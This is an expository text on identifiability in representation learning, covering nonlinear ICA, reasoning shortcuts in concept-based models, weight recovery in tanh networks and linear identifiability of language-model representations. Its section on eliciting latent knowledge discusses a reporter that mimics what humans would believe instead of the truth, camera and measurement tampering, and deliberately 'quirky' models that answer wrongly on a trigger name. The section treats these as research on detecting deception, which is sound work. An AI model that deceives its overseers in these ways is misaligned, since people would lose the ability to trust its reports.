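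Two other approaches do without u and restrict the model instead. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) assume that every latent is the only one shared by some set of observed variables. For example, if x₁ depends on z₁ and z₂, x₂ on z₂ and z₃, and x₃ on z₁ and z₃, then x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃. Most ways of mixing the latents would add dependencies, so searching for the explanation with the fewest dependencies recovers the originals. The total wait and the difference between the waits don't meet the assumption, because each depends on both waits. A network in which every output depends on every intermediate step wouldn't meet it either.

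*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latents form clusters, each with a normal distribution, and that f is continuous, invertible and made of linear pieces. The cluster then plays a role similar to that of u, although the observer doesn't know which cluster an observation belongs to or how many clusters there are. Under these assumptions, the latents are identifiable up to a linear map and a shift. If they are also independent within each cluster, and there are two clusters between which every latent's variance changes by a different factor, only the latents' order, units and zero points remain undetermined. The paper gives counterexamples showing that the guarantee fails if either f or the distribution of the latents is arbitrary.

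| Source of information | Main assumption | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Observed context or time | Latents are independent within each context, and contexts vary in enough ways | Each latent up to order and a separate function; for normal latents with changing means only, a linear mixture |
| Pairs | The members differ in one latent, and the pairs cover every latent | Each latent up to order and a separate function |
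| Interventions, with linear mixing | Some environment fixes either latent of any pair without the other | Each latent up to order and scale, and the causal graph |
| Sparse mixing | Each latent is the only one that some set of observed variables shares | Each latent up to order and a separate function |
| Normal clusters | f consists of linear pieces | A linear map and shift, or each latent up to order, scale and shift if the variances differ suitably |

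Such assumptions can be hard to check from data. A function with many small linear pieces can follow a smooth curve so closely that the two produce almost the same observations, yet the cluster theorem covers only the function with linear pieces. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) argues that identifiability results can matter in practice only if they still hold approximately when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Knowing a network's architecture would help check this assumption, since some networks compute functions made of linear pieces, but language models also contain curved operations.

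### How much data recovery takes

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, and results on limited data are newer and fewer. For the linear mixtures that Lee and colleagues study, the error in the recovered mixing weights shrinks in proportion to

√(r log(pn) / n),

where n is the number of observations, p is the number of observed variables and r is the largest number of latents left free in any environment. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, four times as much data halves the error. Their method also finds the exact causal graph with high probability, provided the weakest causal link isn't too weak for the amount of data.

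For nonlinear mixtures with observed contexts, Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a required sample size proportional to

d / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of latents, ε is the acceptable error and Δ measures how far apart the two most similar contexts are. The formula can't hold in general, because Δ measures whether contexts differ but not whether they differ in enough directions. Normal latents with changing means can have a large Δ, and no amount of data will remove their rotation.

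The experiments give the formula little support. It predicts that the error will fall by more than three quarters as the sample grows from 500 to 10,000, but in the best of 15 training set-ups the error barely changed. With 5,000 observations and ten latents, the error was 0.10 in one experiment but between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same Δ. Jiang attributes the failure to imperfect training and reports that the error fell with more data when training started near the true solution.

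### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Text may depend on thousands of latent variables, and an analyst may care about five. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore try to recover only chosen concepts. They treat a concept as a direction a in the space of latents, so that its value for a given observation is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. Someone then filters a baseline dataset for observations where this value is close to some target b. The filter is slightly noisy, so the latents in the filtered dataset have a density proportional to

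p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²),

where p(z) is their density in the baseline data. Comparing the two datasets cancels p(z), however complicated it is, so the latents don't have to be independent. Only the part that depends on the chosen concept remains.

Including the baseline, n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets are enough to recover the values of n concepts up to order, unit and zero point. The approach of Khemakhem and colleagues would need 2n + 1. For five concepts, that means seven datasets instead of eleven, even if there are a thousand latents in total. The method doesn't require knowing which concepts each dataset was selected for, but for any two concepts, some dataset must be selected for the first and not the second. In tests on artificial data, Rajendran and colleagues recovered two to four concepts from three to eight latents, with average correlations between 0.86 and 0.98.

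Sentiment and topic show why the last condition matters. Let s be how positive a text is, and t how much it is about food. Four datasets could be enough to separate them: unfiltered texts, very positive texts on any topic, texts about food with any sentiment, and mildly negative texts that barely mention food. Now suppose that every filter selects for both concepts at once, with targets b and c. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the filter is

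−(s² + t²) / 2σ² + (bs + ct) / σ².

Rotating (s, t) and (b, c) by the same angle leaves this unchanged, so the pair (s + t)/√2 and (t − s)/√2 fits any number of datasets as well as sentiment and topic do.

The case is worse if every positive prompt is about food and every negative one is about cars, because sentiment and topic then always vary together. An analyst who sees that a model treats the two groups differently can't tell which property is responsible. A better algorithm won't help, but adding a few negative prompts about food, such as complaints about restaurants, would. The other methods have a similar requirement, since their contexts, pairs or interventions must change one concept without changing the other.

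### Prompts as auxiliary information

These results suggest that prompts from varied contexts, pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, and labels on some examples could help explain a language model. The model's output probabilities would replace the recordings, and its intermediate steps would replace the latents.

Prompt pairs that change only one concept can be hard to construct. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the state, but also the city and the county. Replacing it with "Houston" changes the city but not the state. The city determines the state, so no pair can change the state without changing the city. Pairs of cities therefore can't isolate a state variable as the theory requires.

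Averaging over many pairs removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. Rajendran and colleagues averaged the differences in a LLaMA model's activations between true and false answers to the same questions, and used the average to make the model more truthful. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7 to 29.5 per cent with their version of the method. They reason that everything except truth should cancel out in the average. But if the true answers were usually longer, length would not cancel out, and the average would combine truth with length.

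Labels are also necessary because, as with latent classes, even full recovery leaves the variables unnamed. To find the variable for sentiment, an analyst has to compare each one with human ratings. If all the positive examples and none of the negative ones contain exclamation marks, a variable that tracks exclamation marks will match the ratings equally well.

A deeper problem with varied contexts is that the concepts recovered depend on which quantities the analyst makes independent. One analyst could study the network that turns two bus timetables into a total wait and a difference by preparing batches of timetables in which the two waits are independent, and changing the distribution of each wait from batch to batch. With enough variety, the theorem recovers the two waits, up to a separate function of each, without assuming that the network's last step is linear. A second analyst could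 instead prepare batches in which the total wait and the first wait's share of it are independent, and the same theorem would recover the total and the share.

Both analysts studied the same network, so at most one of them can have found its intermediate steps. Each assumed that the steps are independent within every batch, but they chose different batches, so different quantities were independent. Someone who already knows the network's output for every input learns nothing more about the network by sorting the inputs into groups. The groups can show which properties of the prompts affect the output, as the restaurant complaints would, but not whether the network computes those properties as intermediate steps.

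Choosing u doesn't always presuppose the concepts in this way. Someone separating two voices in a recording can use time as u without knowing anything about the voices. The speakers, not the analyst, determine whether the voices are independent within each segment, and the data can count against that assumption. Some independent pair of variables always exists for a single segment, but across many segments, usually no one pair is independent in all of them unless the assumption is at least roughly true. When an analyst writes the prompts, a good fit is much weaker evidence because the analyst has arranged the independence in advance.

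## Concepts learned only through the final answer

Engineers can ensure that a network has intermediate steps by building them in. A *concept-based model* has two parts. Its *concept extractor* turns an input, such as a photograph, into values for a short list of named concepts, and its *inference layer* computes the answer from those values alone. For the Dallas question, the extractor would output a state and the inference layer would turn the state into a capital. Anyone can read the value of the variable called "state", but the name doesn't guarantee that the variable tracks the state.

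Labelling the concepts in every training example would help, but it is expensive, so developers often train on final answers alone. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which a learned extractor identifies concepts in the input and an inference layer applies logical rules written in advance. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever there is a red light. The car still stops exactly when it should, so no amount of data on stopping and going can reveal the mix-up. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a set of learned concepts that yields the right answers but differs from the intended concepts.

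Swapping the two concepts is only one way the extractor can be wrong while the car still acts correctly. The extractor has to report "neither" correctly, because that is the only case where the car may go. But it can report each of the other three cases (pedestrian, red light, both) as any of those three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 extractors that always give the right action, only one of which is the intended one.

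When we divided a function f into g(h(x)), we could choose both g and h freely. Here the analyst knows g, but this helps only where different concepts lead to different answers. Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules give the same answer for two combinations of concepts, the extractor is not identifiable, even with unlimited data and correct rules, unless something restricts which functions it can compute. More thorough training doesn't help either. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* describes shortcuts as unintended optima, so a model with a shortcut may already fit its training data perfectly.

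Shortcuts do no harm if we only want correct answers and the task never changes, but they matter when someone reuses the concepts. For example, a new rule might let an ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. If the model had swapped the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", the ambulance would drive at a pedestrian. The model's explanations would also be wrong, since it would cite a red light when it stopped for a person. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be worthless if it took its definition of "pedestrian" from the extractor.

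### Counting the shortcuts for two digits

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that receives images of two handwritten digits and must predict whether their sum is odd. The concepts are the two digits. The same extractor processes each image separately, and the inference layer adds the results and outputs the parity of the sum.

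We can count the shortcuts by hand if we use only the digits 0 to 4. We write α(g) for the digit that the extractor reports when the true digit is g. Every answer is right if α(g₁) + α(g₂) has the same parity as g₁ + g₂ for every pair. So if the extractor changes the parity of one digit, it must change the parity of all of them to keep every answer right.

- **Parity preserved:** 0, 2 and 4 can each become any of three even digits, and 1 and 3 can each become either odd digit. That gives 3³ × 2² = 108 extractors.
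- **Parity flipped:** 0, 2 and 4 can each become either odd digit, and 1 and 3 can each become any of three even digits. That gives 2³ × 3² = 72 extractors.

Of these 180 extractors, 179 are wrong. One of them outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another swaps 0 and 2 but identifies the other digits correctly.

The inference layer can also be learned, which gives the model more freedom. The digits the extractor reports are then only codes, and the layer is a table that gives an answer for each pair of codes. Consistently renaming the digits does no harm if the table reverses the renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its learned concepts c and inference layer β satisfy

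c = ψ(Pg) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹ψ⁻¹(c)),

where g is the list of true concepts and β\* is the true rule. P changes the order of the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each one separately. A model that fits the training data perfectly without having the intended semantics has a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The fault may lie in the concepts, in the inference layer or in both.

For the digits 0 to 4, a learned table can give the right answers as long as no even digit shares a code with an odd one. If 1 and 3 share a code, there are five choices for that code and four for each even digit, giving 5 × 4³ = 320 extractors. If they have different codes, there are 5 × 4 × 3³ = 540. Of these 860 extractors, 120 give every digit its own code and so only rename the digits. The other 740 give some digits the same code and are joint shortcuts.

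The total is far larger if we also count tables that differ only in entries the model never uses. An extractor that uses two codes needs only four of the table's 25 entries, so the other 21 can take any values, which allows about two million tables. Adding up the possible tables for all 860 extractors gives about 58 million solutions.

Published counts for this task follow a different convention. In their main text, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed inference layer and about 100,000 with a learned one, for digits "in the range [0, 4]". But those figures fit four digits, 0 to 3, if the extractor may also pass on the two digits in either order. With four digits, 16 extractors preserve parity and 16 flip it, and allowing either order doubles the total to 64 solutions, including the intended one. The figure of 100,000 also counts differences in unused table entries. The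 five-digit figures in their appendix, about 370 and about 116 million, also fit the hand counts after doubling.

### When final answers are enough

If the model has to output the sum instead of its parity, the shortcuts disappear. With a fixed inference layer, every pair of digits must satisfy α(g₁) + α(g₂) = g₁ + g₂. For two images of the same digit, this becomes 2α(g) = 2g, so α(g) = g. With a learned inference layer, every digit needs its own code because doubling different digits gives different sums, so the codes can differ from the true digits only by renaming.

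This argument holds only if the extractor processes the two images separately. An extractor that took both images at once could report 3 and 6 for a 4 and a 5 and still get the sum right. The training set must also contain enough pairs. Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right.

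Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat each training example as a constraint and ask whether only one assignment of concepts satisfies them all. In one of their examples, the training data contain the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine 0 and 1. The extractor could still read the digits 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Only the correct reading gives all five digits different values, so these sums identify the digits only if we assume that no two digits share a value.

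A quick test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values and check whether the constraints still hold. A set of constraints passes if every swap breaks at least one of them. Takemura and colleagues prove that constraints with a unique one-to-one solution always pass. But constraints with several solutions can pass too. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraint is that each value follows the previous one in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two values breaks the constraint, but shifting all three by one does not. Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding in general whether a set of constraints has only one solution is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their software searches for a second solution and proposes extra constraints if it finds one.

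Bortolotti and colleagues prove a general identifiability theorem for models with a learned inference layer. It has the following conditions:

1. Each input determines its true concepts.
2. The true concepts determine the answer.
3. The learned concepts have the same possible values as the true ones, and the model is flexible enough to represent any extractor and inference layer.
4. Uncertainty between two combinations of concepts with different answers always leaves the model less confident in its answer than the more decisive combination would alone.
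5. There are no deterministic joint shortcuts, which are those where the extractor and inference layer give definite outputs instead of probabilities.

Every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible then has the intended semantics. The theorem makes an infinite search finite, because an analyst who has ruled out all deterministic shortcuts doesn't have to check the probabilistic ones. The fourth condition fails for some inference layers, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it holds for several popular designs.

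The third condition requires the analyst to choose the list of concepts in advance, and this choice affects the result. In the parity task, if the concept for each image is only whether the digit is odd, a learned table must use different codes for odd and even digits, and no joint shortcut remains. The parity of the sum determines these coarser concepts, up to their names, but it does not determine the digits themselves.

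### What trained models learned

Training may not find shortcuts even when they exist. Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of concept-based model on all ten digits, using only the final answers. They scored answers and concepts by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the learned codes to digits as favourably as possible, so renaming alone didn't lower their score.

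| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| The same, with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Several extractors sharing one inference layer | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
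| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

On sums, which allow no shortcuts, most models recovered the digits. On parity, every model scored at least 0.90 for its answers but below 0.50 for its concepts. This happened even when the models were given the correct rule, as the hand count suggests it would.

On the parity task, Deep Symbolic Learning identified 20 per cent of the digits correctly, as we would expect if it merged the ten digits into two codes, one for even and one for odd. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such merging to a bias in training towards simple solutions. The self-explaining network hardly merged any digits but still scored only 0.49 for concepts. Its inference layer can change from one input to the next, which gives it other ways to fit the answers.

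Two harder tasks gave similar results. On computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, the three models tested scored 0.99 for answers and between 0.19 and 0.25 for concepts. On real driving images with 21 concepts, two models scored about 0.44 for concepts, and 0.62 and 0.69 for actions. The driving result is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because a model that often chooses the wrong action may simply have learned the task badly.

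Bortolotti and colleagues also left some pairs out of training to see how shortcuts affect new cases. The concept bottleneck network trained on pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A model could answer all of these correctly by coding even as 0 and odd as 1 and subtracting the second code from the first. The test used only pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, for which subtraction gives −1, an invalid answer.

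| Extra information in training | Answers on familiar kinds of pair | Answers on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct answers for true concepts, given to the inference layer | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Teaching the inference layer the correct rule made no difference on its own, presumably because the extractor did not give it the true digits. With concept labels alone, the layer could still learn the wrong rule for the missing pairs. Combining the two methods produced good answers, but when the layer received the true digits for the new pairs directly, it averaged only 0.69, with large differences between runs.

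### What narrows the possibilities

The hand count helps explain why partial remedies often leave the concepts unidentified. With digits 0 to 4 and a fixed parity rule, labelling every 0 reduces the 180 possible extractors to 36. Labelling 1, 2 and 3 as well still leaves three, because the extractor could report 4 as 0, 2 or 4. Requiring a different code for every digit instead, with no labels, leaves 12, because the three even digits can swap codes with each other and so can the two odd ones.

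A second task that uses the same concepts can rule out more extractors. Suppose the model must also give the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. When both images show the same digit g, a correct answer requires α(g) and g to leave the same remainder. So the extractor must read 2 correctly, but it can confuse 0 with 3 and 1 with 4, which leaves 16 extractors. Both confusions change a digit's parity. Since 2 keeps its parity, the parity task requires the other digits to keep theirs, so the two tasks together leave only the intended extractor.

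Bortolotti and colleagues recommend using several tasks on theoretical grounds but didn't test this. They warn that it can be hard to find enough varied tasks that share the same concepts. In their experiments on parity, concept labels improved every measure. They also tried *contrastive learning*, which trains the extractor to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. This reduced the merging of digits but did not improve the concept scores.

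Requiring the model to rebuild each image from its concepts did not help in these experiments, although in theory it should also prevent merging, since a 2 and a 4 look different. One possible reason is that the model's separate variables for handwriting style could also carry information about which digit it was, which the theoretical guarantee assumes they don't.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

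Concept labels are the most reliable of these remedies, but people can label only what they can recognise. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this limit with a thought experiment. A network called the *predictor* controls a vault that holds a diamond. Given a plan of action, it predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look normal. The predictor might still represent the theft internally, because it has to model what happens in the vault to predict the video.

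Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider training a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the training answers for cases they can check. Two different reporters would fit those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

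| Diamond in the vault? | Diamond on the video? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

As in the parity task with missing pairs, training covers only cases where the intended rule and its rival agree, and the rival fails where they differ. The confusion of pedestrians with red lights is different because it fits every possible case. Here, a single correct label from the third row would rule out the human simulator. But a person who could not tell that a thief had tampered with the camera would label that case "yes", which would favour the human simulator over the direct translator.

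The reporter we get therefore depends on which of the solutions that fit the data training tends to produce. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising slow reporters, since a human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. This would fail if the predictor's concepts were so unlike ours that translating them took even longer. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, and they found a counterexample to every proposal they examined. These counterexamples don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. If the predictor has a simple internal variable for the diamond's location, reading it could be much easier than simulating a person, and training might produce a direct translator without any special effort.

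In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, without using human answers. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained the probe to assign the two versions probabilities that added up to 1 and were close to 0 or 1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

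Truth meets these two requirements, but so do many other properties. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Any yes-or-no property of a question will do, such as whether it mentions an animal. If the question has the property, the "yes" version gets probability 1 and the "no" version gets 0, and otherwise the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and leave no uncertainty. In one of their experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words to each text, and the method often learned to detect which word was added instead of what was true. A human simulator's answers would meet the requirements too, because a person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its negation.

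Probes trained on labels have done better in tests where the experimenters know the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They trained probes on texts without that name and tested them on texts with it. True statements are easier to separate from false ones in truthful contexts than in untruthful ones, and the best probe recovered 89 per cent of that difference, or 75 per cent when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

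The probes often found the correct answer inside these models even when the models gave a wrong one, which is encouraging for direct translation. But the experimenters created the errors themselves and tied them to a single name. If a predictor represents facts that no person could check, it might represent them quite differently from the easy cases in the training set.

Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied a problem closer to the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the real outcome is a failure. A detector must distinguish real successes from tampering without labelled examples of both. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

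## What a network's outputs reveal about its internal representations

A probe needs access to a network's activations. For some networks, an observer who sees only the outputs could in principle work out every weight, and then compute every activation from the weights. This is possible even though a function f can be divided into g(h(x)) in many ways, because the observer knows what kind of units the network contains, which rules out most of the divisions.

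### Recovering the weights

From the outputs of y = abx, an observer can learn only the product ab. If the intermediate step instead applies tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, then y = a tanh(bx). The slope at x = 0 is still ab, but for large x the output levels off at a if b is positive and at −a if b is negative. An observer who measures a slope of 6 and a level of 2 therefore knows that a and b are either 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. Both pairs give the same outputs because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

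Sussmann proved a general result of this kind in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. With one input and one output, such a network computes

y = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙx + bₙ) + s.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, state the conditions, which ensure that no unit is redundant:

- Every unit responds to the input, so no wᵢ is zero.
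- Every unit affects the output, so no aᵢ is zero.
- No two units have the same incoming weight and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

If two networks meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except for the order and signs of the units. This follows because different tanh curves are linearly independent. If we subtract one network's formula from the other's, the result is zero everywhere, so each curve in one network must cancel against a matching curve in the other. With ten units, about 3.7 billion sets of weights fit the outputs, but they differ only in the order and signs of the units.

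Fefferman extended the result in 1994 to tanh networks with any number of layers. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) lists the conditions. Within a layer, the biases must be nonzero and differ in size. Every unit must connect to every unit in the next layer, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not be a fraction with a small denominator. Randomly drawn weights satisfy these conditions with probability one. When the conditions hold, the function determines even the number of layers. Fefferman's proof extends the function to complex numbers and recovers the architecture from the points where it becomes infinite. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later settled the question for tanh networks with more general wiring.

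The activation function matters. Let ρ(x) be x clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out an identity that amounts to

ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1).

Two units of this kind, one for each half of the range, can therefore replace a single unit without changing any output, so the observer cannot even tell how many units the network has.

The theorems also require exact outputs. Take two tanh units with incoming weights of 1, biases of 0.000001 and 0, and outgoing weights of 1,000 and −1,000. They nearly cancel, so their combined output never exceeds 0.001, and slightly noisy measurements would not distinguish them from a network that always outputs zero. Bioli and colleagues proved that weights cannot grow without limit in this way when the outputs approach those of a network of the same size with no redundant units. Their result doesn't establish how precise the measurements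 have to be.

Exact outputs for all real inputs are also far more than we usually mean by a system's behaviour. One tanh network could compute the parity of three bits by first computing a ⊕ b, and another by first computing b ⊕ c, and they would agree on all eight inputs. If both met Fefferman's conditions, they would have to disagree on some fractional inputs, and an observer could use those to identify which intermediate value each network computes. But users can enter only whole tokens into a language model, and language models contain attention and other operations that these theorems don't cover.

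Even an observer who succeeded completely would have only what the researchers who studied modular addition had from the start, and they still disagreed about the network's algorithm. We can know that a unit computes tanh(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) without knowing whether it represents "Texas", and a concept may correspond to a pattern across many units.

### The final representation, up to a linear map

For language models there is a result that doesn't need fractional inputs. At its last step, a language model has turned the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, the context vector f(x). Each token y (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of M numbers, the token vector g(y). The inner product f(x)·g(y), which adds up the products of matching entries, is the token's score. The model converts scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

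p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / ∑ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Suppose that a second model, with context vectors f̃(x) and token vectors g̃(y) of the same length, gives the same probabilities for every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the two models' context vectors are then equal up to a linear map:

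1. Choose a reference token y₀. In the ratio p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x), the denominators cancel, so its logarithm is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The second model has the same ratios, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).
3. Write this equation for M different tokens. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of matrices L and L̃, the equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x).
4. If L and L̃ are invertible, f(x) = Af̃(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ is the same for every text.

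Step 4 requires the *diversity condition*, which is that at least M + 1 tokens have vectors pointing in enough different directions. The theorems on auxiliary information similarly require contexts that vary in enough ways. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries in each vector, and Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make it extremely unlikely that the condition fails.

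The theorem is less surprising given that, by step 3, the log odds of M tokens are a linear function of the context vector. The final representation is therefore a compact record of the output probabilities, and an observer who knows all of them effectively knows the representation, up to an unknown choice of coordinates.

Suppose one model's context vectors have two entries, p for language (1 for English, −1 for French) and q for sentiment (1 for positive, −1 for negative). A model with the entries p + q and p + 2q produces the same outputs if its token vectors are adjusted to match, so the outputs don't reveal which coordinates a model uses.

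| Text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| English, positive | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| English, negative | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| French, positive | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| French, negative | (−1, −1) | (−2, −3) |

A straight line separates English from French in both models. In the second, p is twice the first entry minus the second, so a linear probe for language would work as well as in the first. Changing English to French also shifts the vector by (−2, 0) in the first model and (−2, −2) in the second, whatever the sentiment.

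However, the individual entries don't mean the same thing in both models. The second model's first entry is 0 both for negative English texts and for positive French ones. The angle between the directions for language and sentiment also differs, at 90 degrees in the first model and 18 in the second. So the outputs can't show that a particular entry encodes language, or that the directions for language and sentiment are at right angles.

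Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, the final layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. The models differ in their outputs and in the length of their vectors, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the pattern is what we would expect from it.

### What equivalent models must share

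*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirements of diversity and equal length. Without them, context vectors can contain information that never affects the output. Suppose we add a third entry to the first model's context vectors, recording the length of the text, and add a zero as the third entry of every token vector. The output probabilities stay the same, but a probe could read the text's length from the final representation.

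Marconato and colleagues therefore project the vectors onto the directions that do affect the probabilities. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when their projected vectors are equal up to suitable linear maps. The number of such directions is the same in every equivalent model, so it is identifiable even if the dimension of the vectors is not. Outside those directions, equivalent models can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. Kalman's result for linear systems similarly leaves part of the internal state undetermined.

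This gives a test for claims about a model's geometry. For example, researchers have often observed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the directions that matter, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. If one model has this property, all equivalent models do.

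The title's "all or none" refers to a similar result about questions. Suppose a text is followed by "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the resulting context vector that determines the answer is a linear function (plus a constant) of the context vector for the text alone. A linear probe on the text's vector can therefore predict the answer before the question is added. If this relationship involves only directions that affect the output, either every equivalent model has it or none does.

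These results don't show that any real model has such properties, or that the properties involve concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that the definitions apply equally to meaningless strings of characters. They add that researchers observe more parallelism than the theory guarantees, since it appears in plots of whole vectors and not only within the directions that matter. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training method, must explain the excess.

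### From shared representations to human concepts

Separately trained models can learn the same representation without recovering the hidden variables that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation *statistically* identifiable if every successful training run produces it, up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if it also matches those variables. Roeder and colleagues proved a result about statistical identifiability. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) argues for structural identifiability.

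They assume that a set of human concepts c, each with finitely many values, generates both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = ∑ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. They then derive

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concept values, given the text. For language and sentiment it has four entries, one for each row of the table above. If the formula is right, training on next-token prediction alone gives a model a linear record of how likely each combination is. That would explain why changing one concept often moves the representation in a constant direction, and why linear probes can detect concepts.

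The derivation needs the diversity condition and a model whose predictions match the true distribution of text. It also needs several assumptions about the concepts:

- Given the concepts, the context says nothing more about the next token. If a story has introduced someone called Maria, "Maria" becomes a likely token later, so even a character's name would have to count as a concept.
- The context and next token together almost determine the concepts.
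- The reference tokens in the proof barely differ in what they imply about the concepts, whether on their own or combined with the context.

The last condition looks very strong, although Liu and colleagues describe their conditions as mild. By Bayes' rule, it forces the odds between two reference tokens to be nearly the same in any two contexts that share a possible combination of concepts. Those odds determine the whole context vector. The representation would then hardly change between such contexts, leaving little variation for the formula to explain, unless the token vectors came close to violating the diversity condition. Liu and colleagues also state that the formula is exact when the context and next token completely determine the concepts, but the terms they drop then generally contain logarithms of zero.

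The matrix A also can't be inverted when there are many concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a context vector has at most some thousands of entries, so infinitely many lists of log probabilities produce the same vector. "Up to a linear map" is therefore a much weaker guarantee here than in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues.

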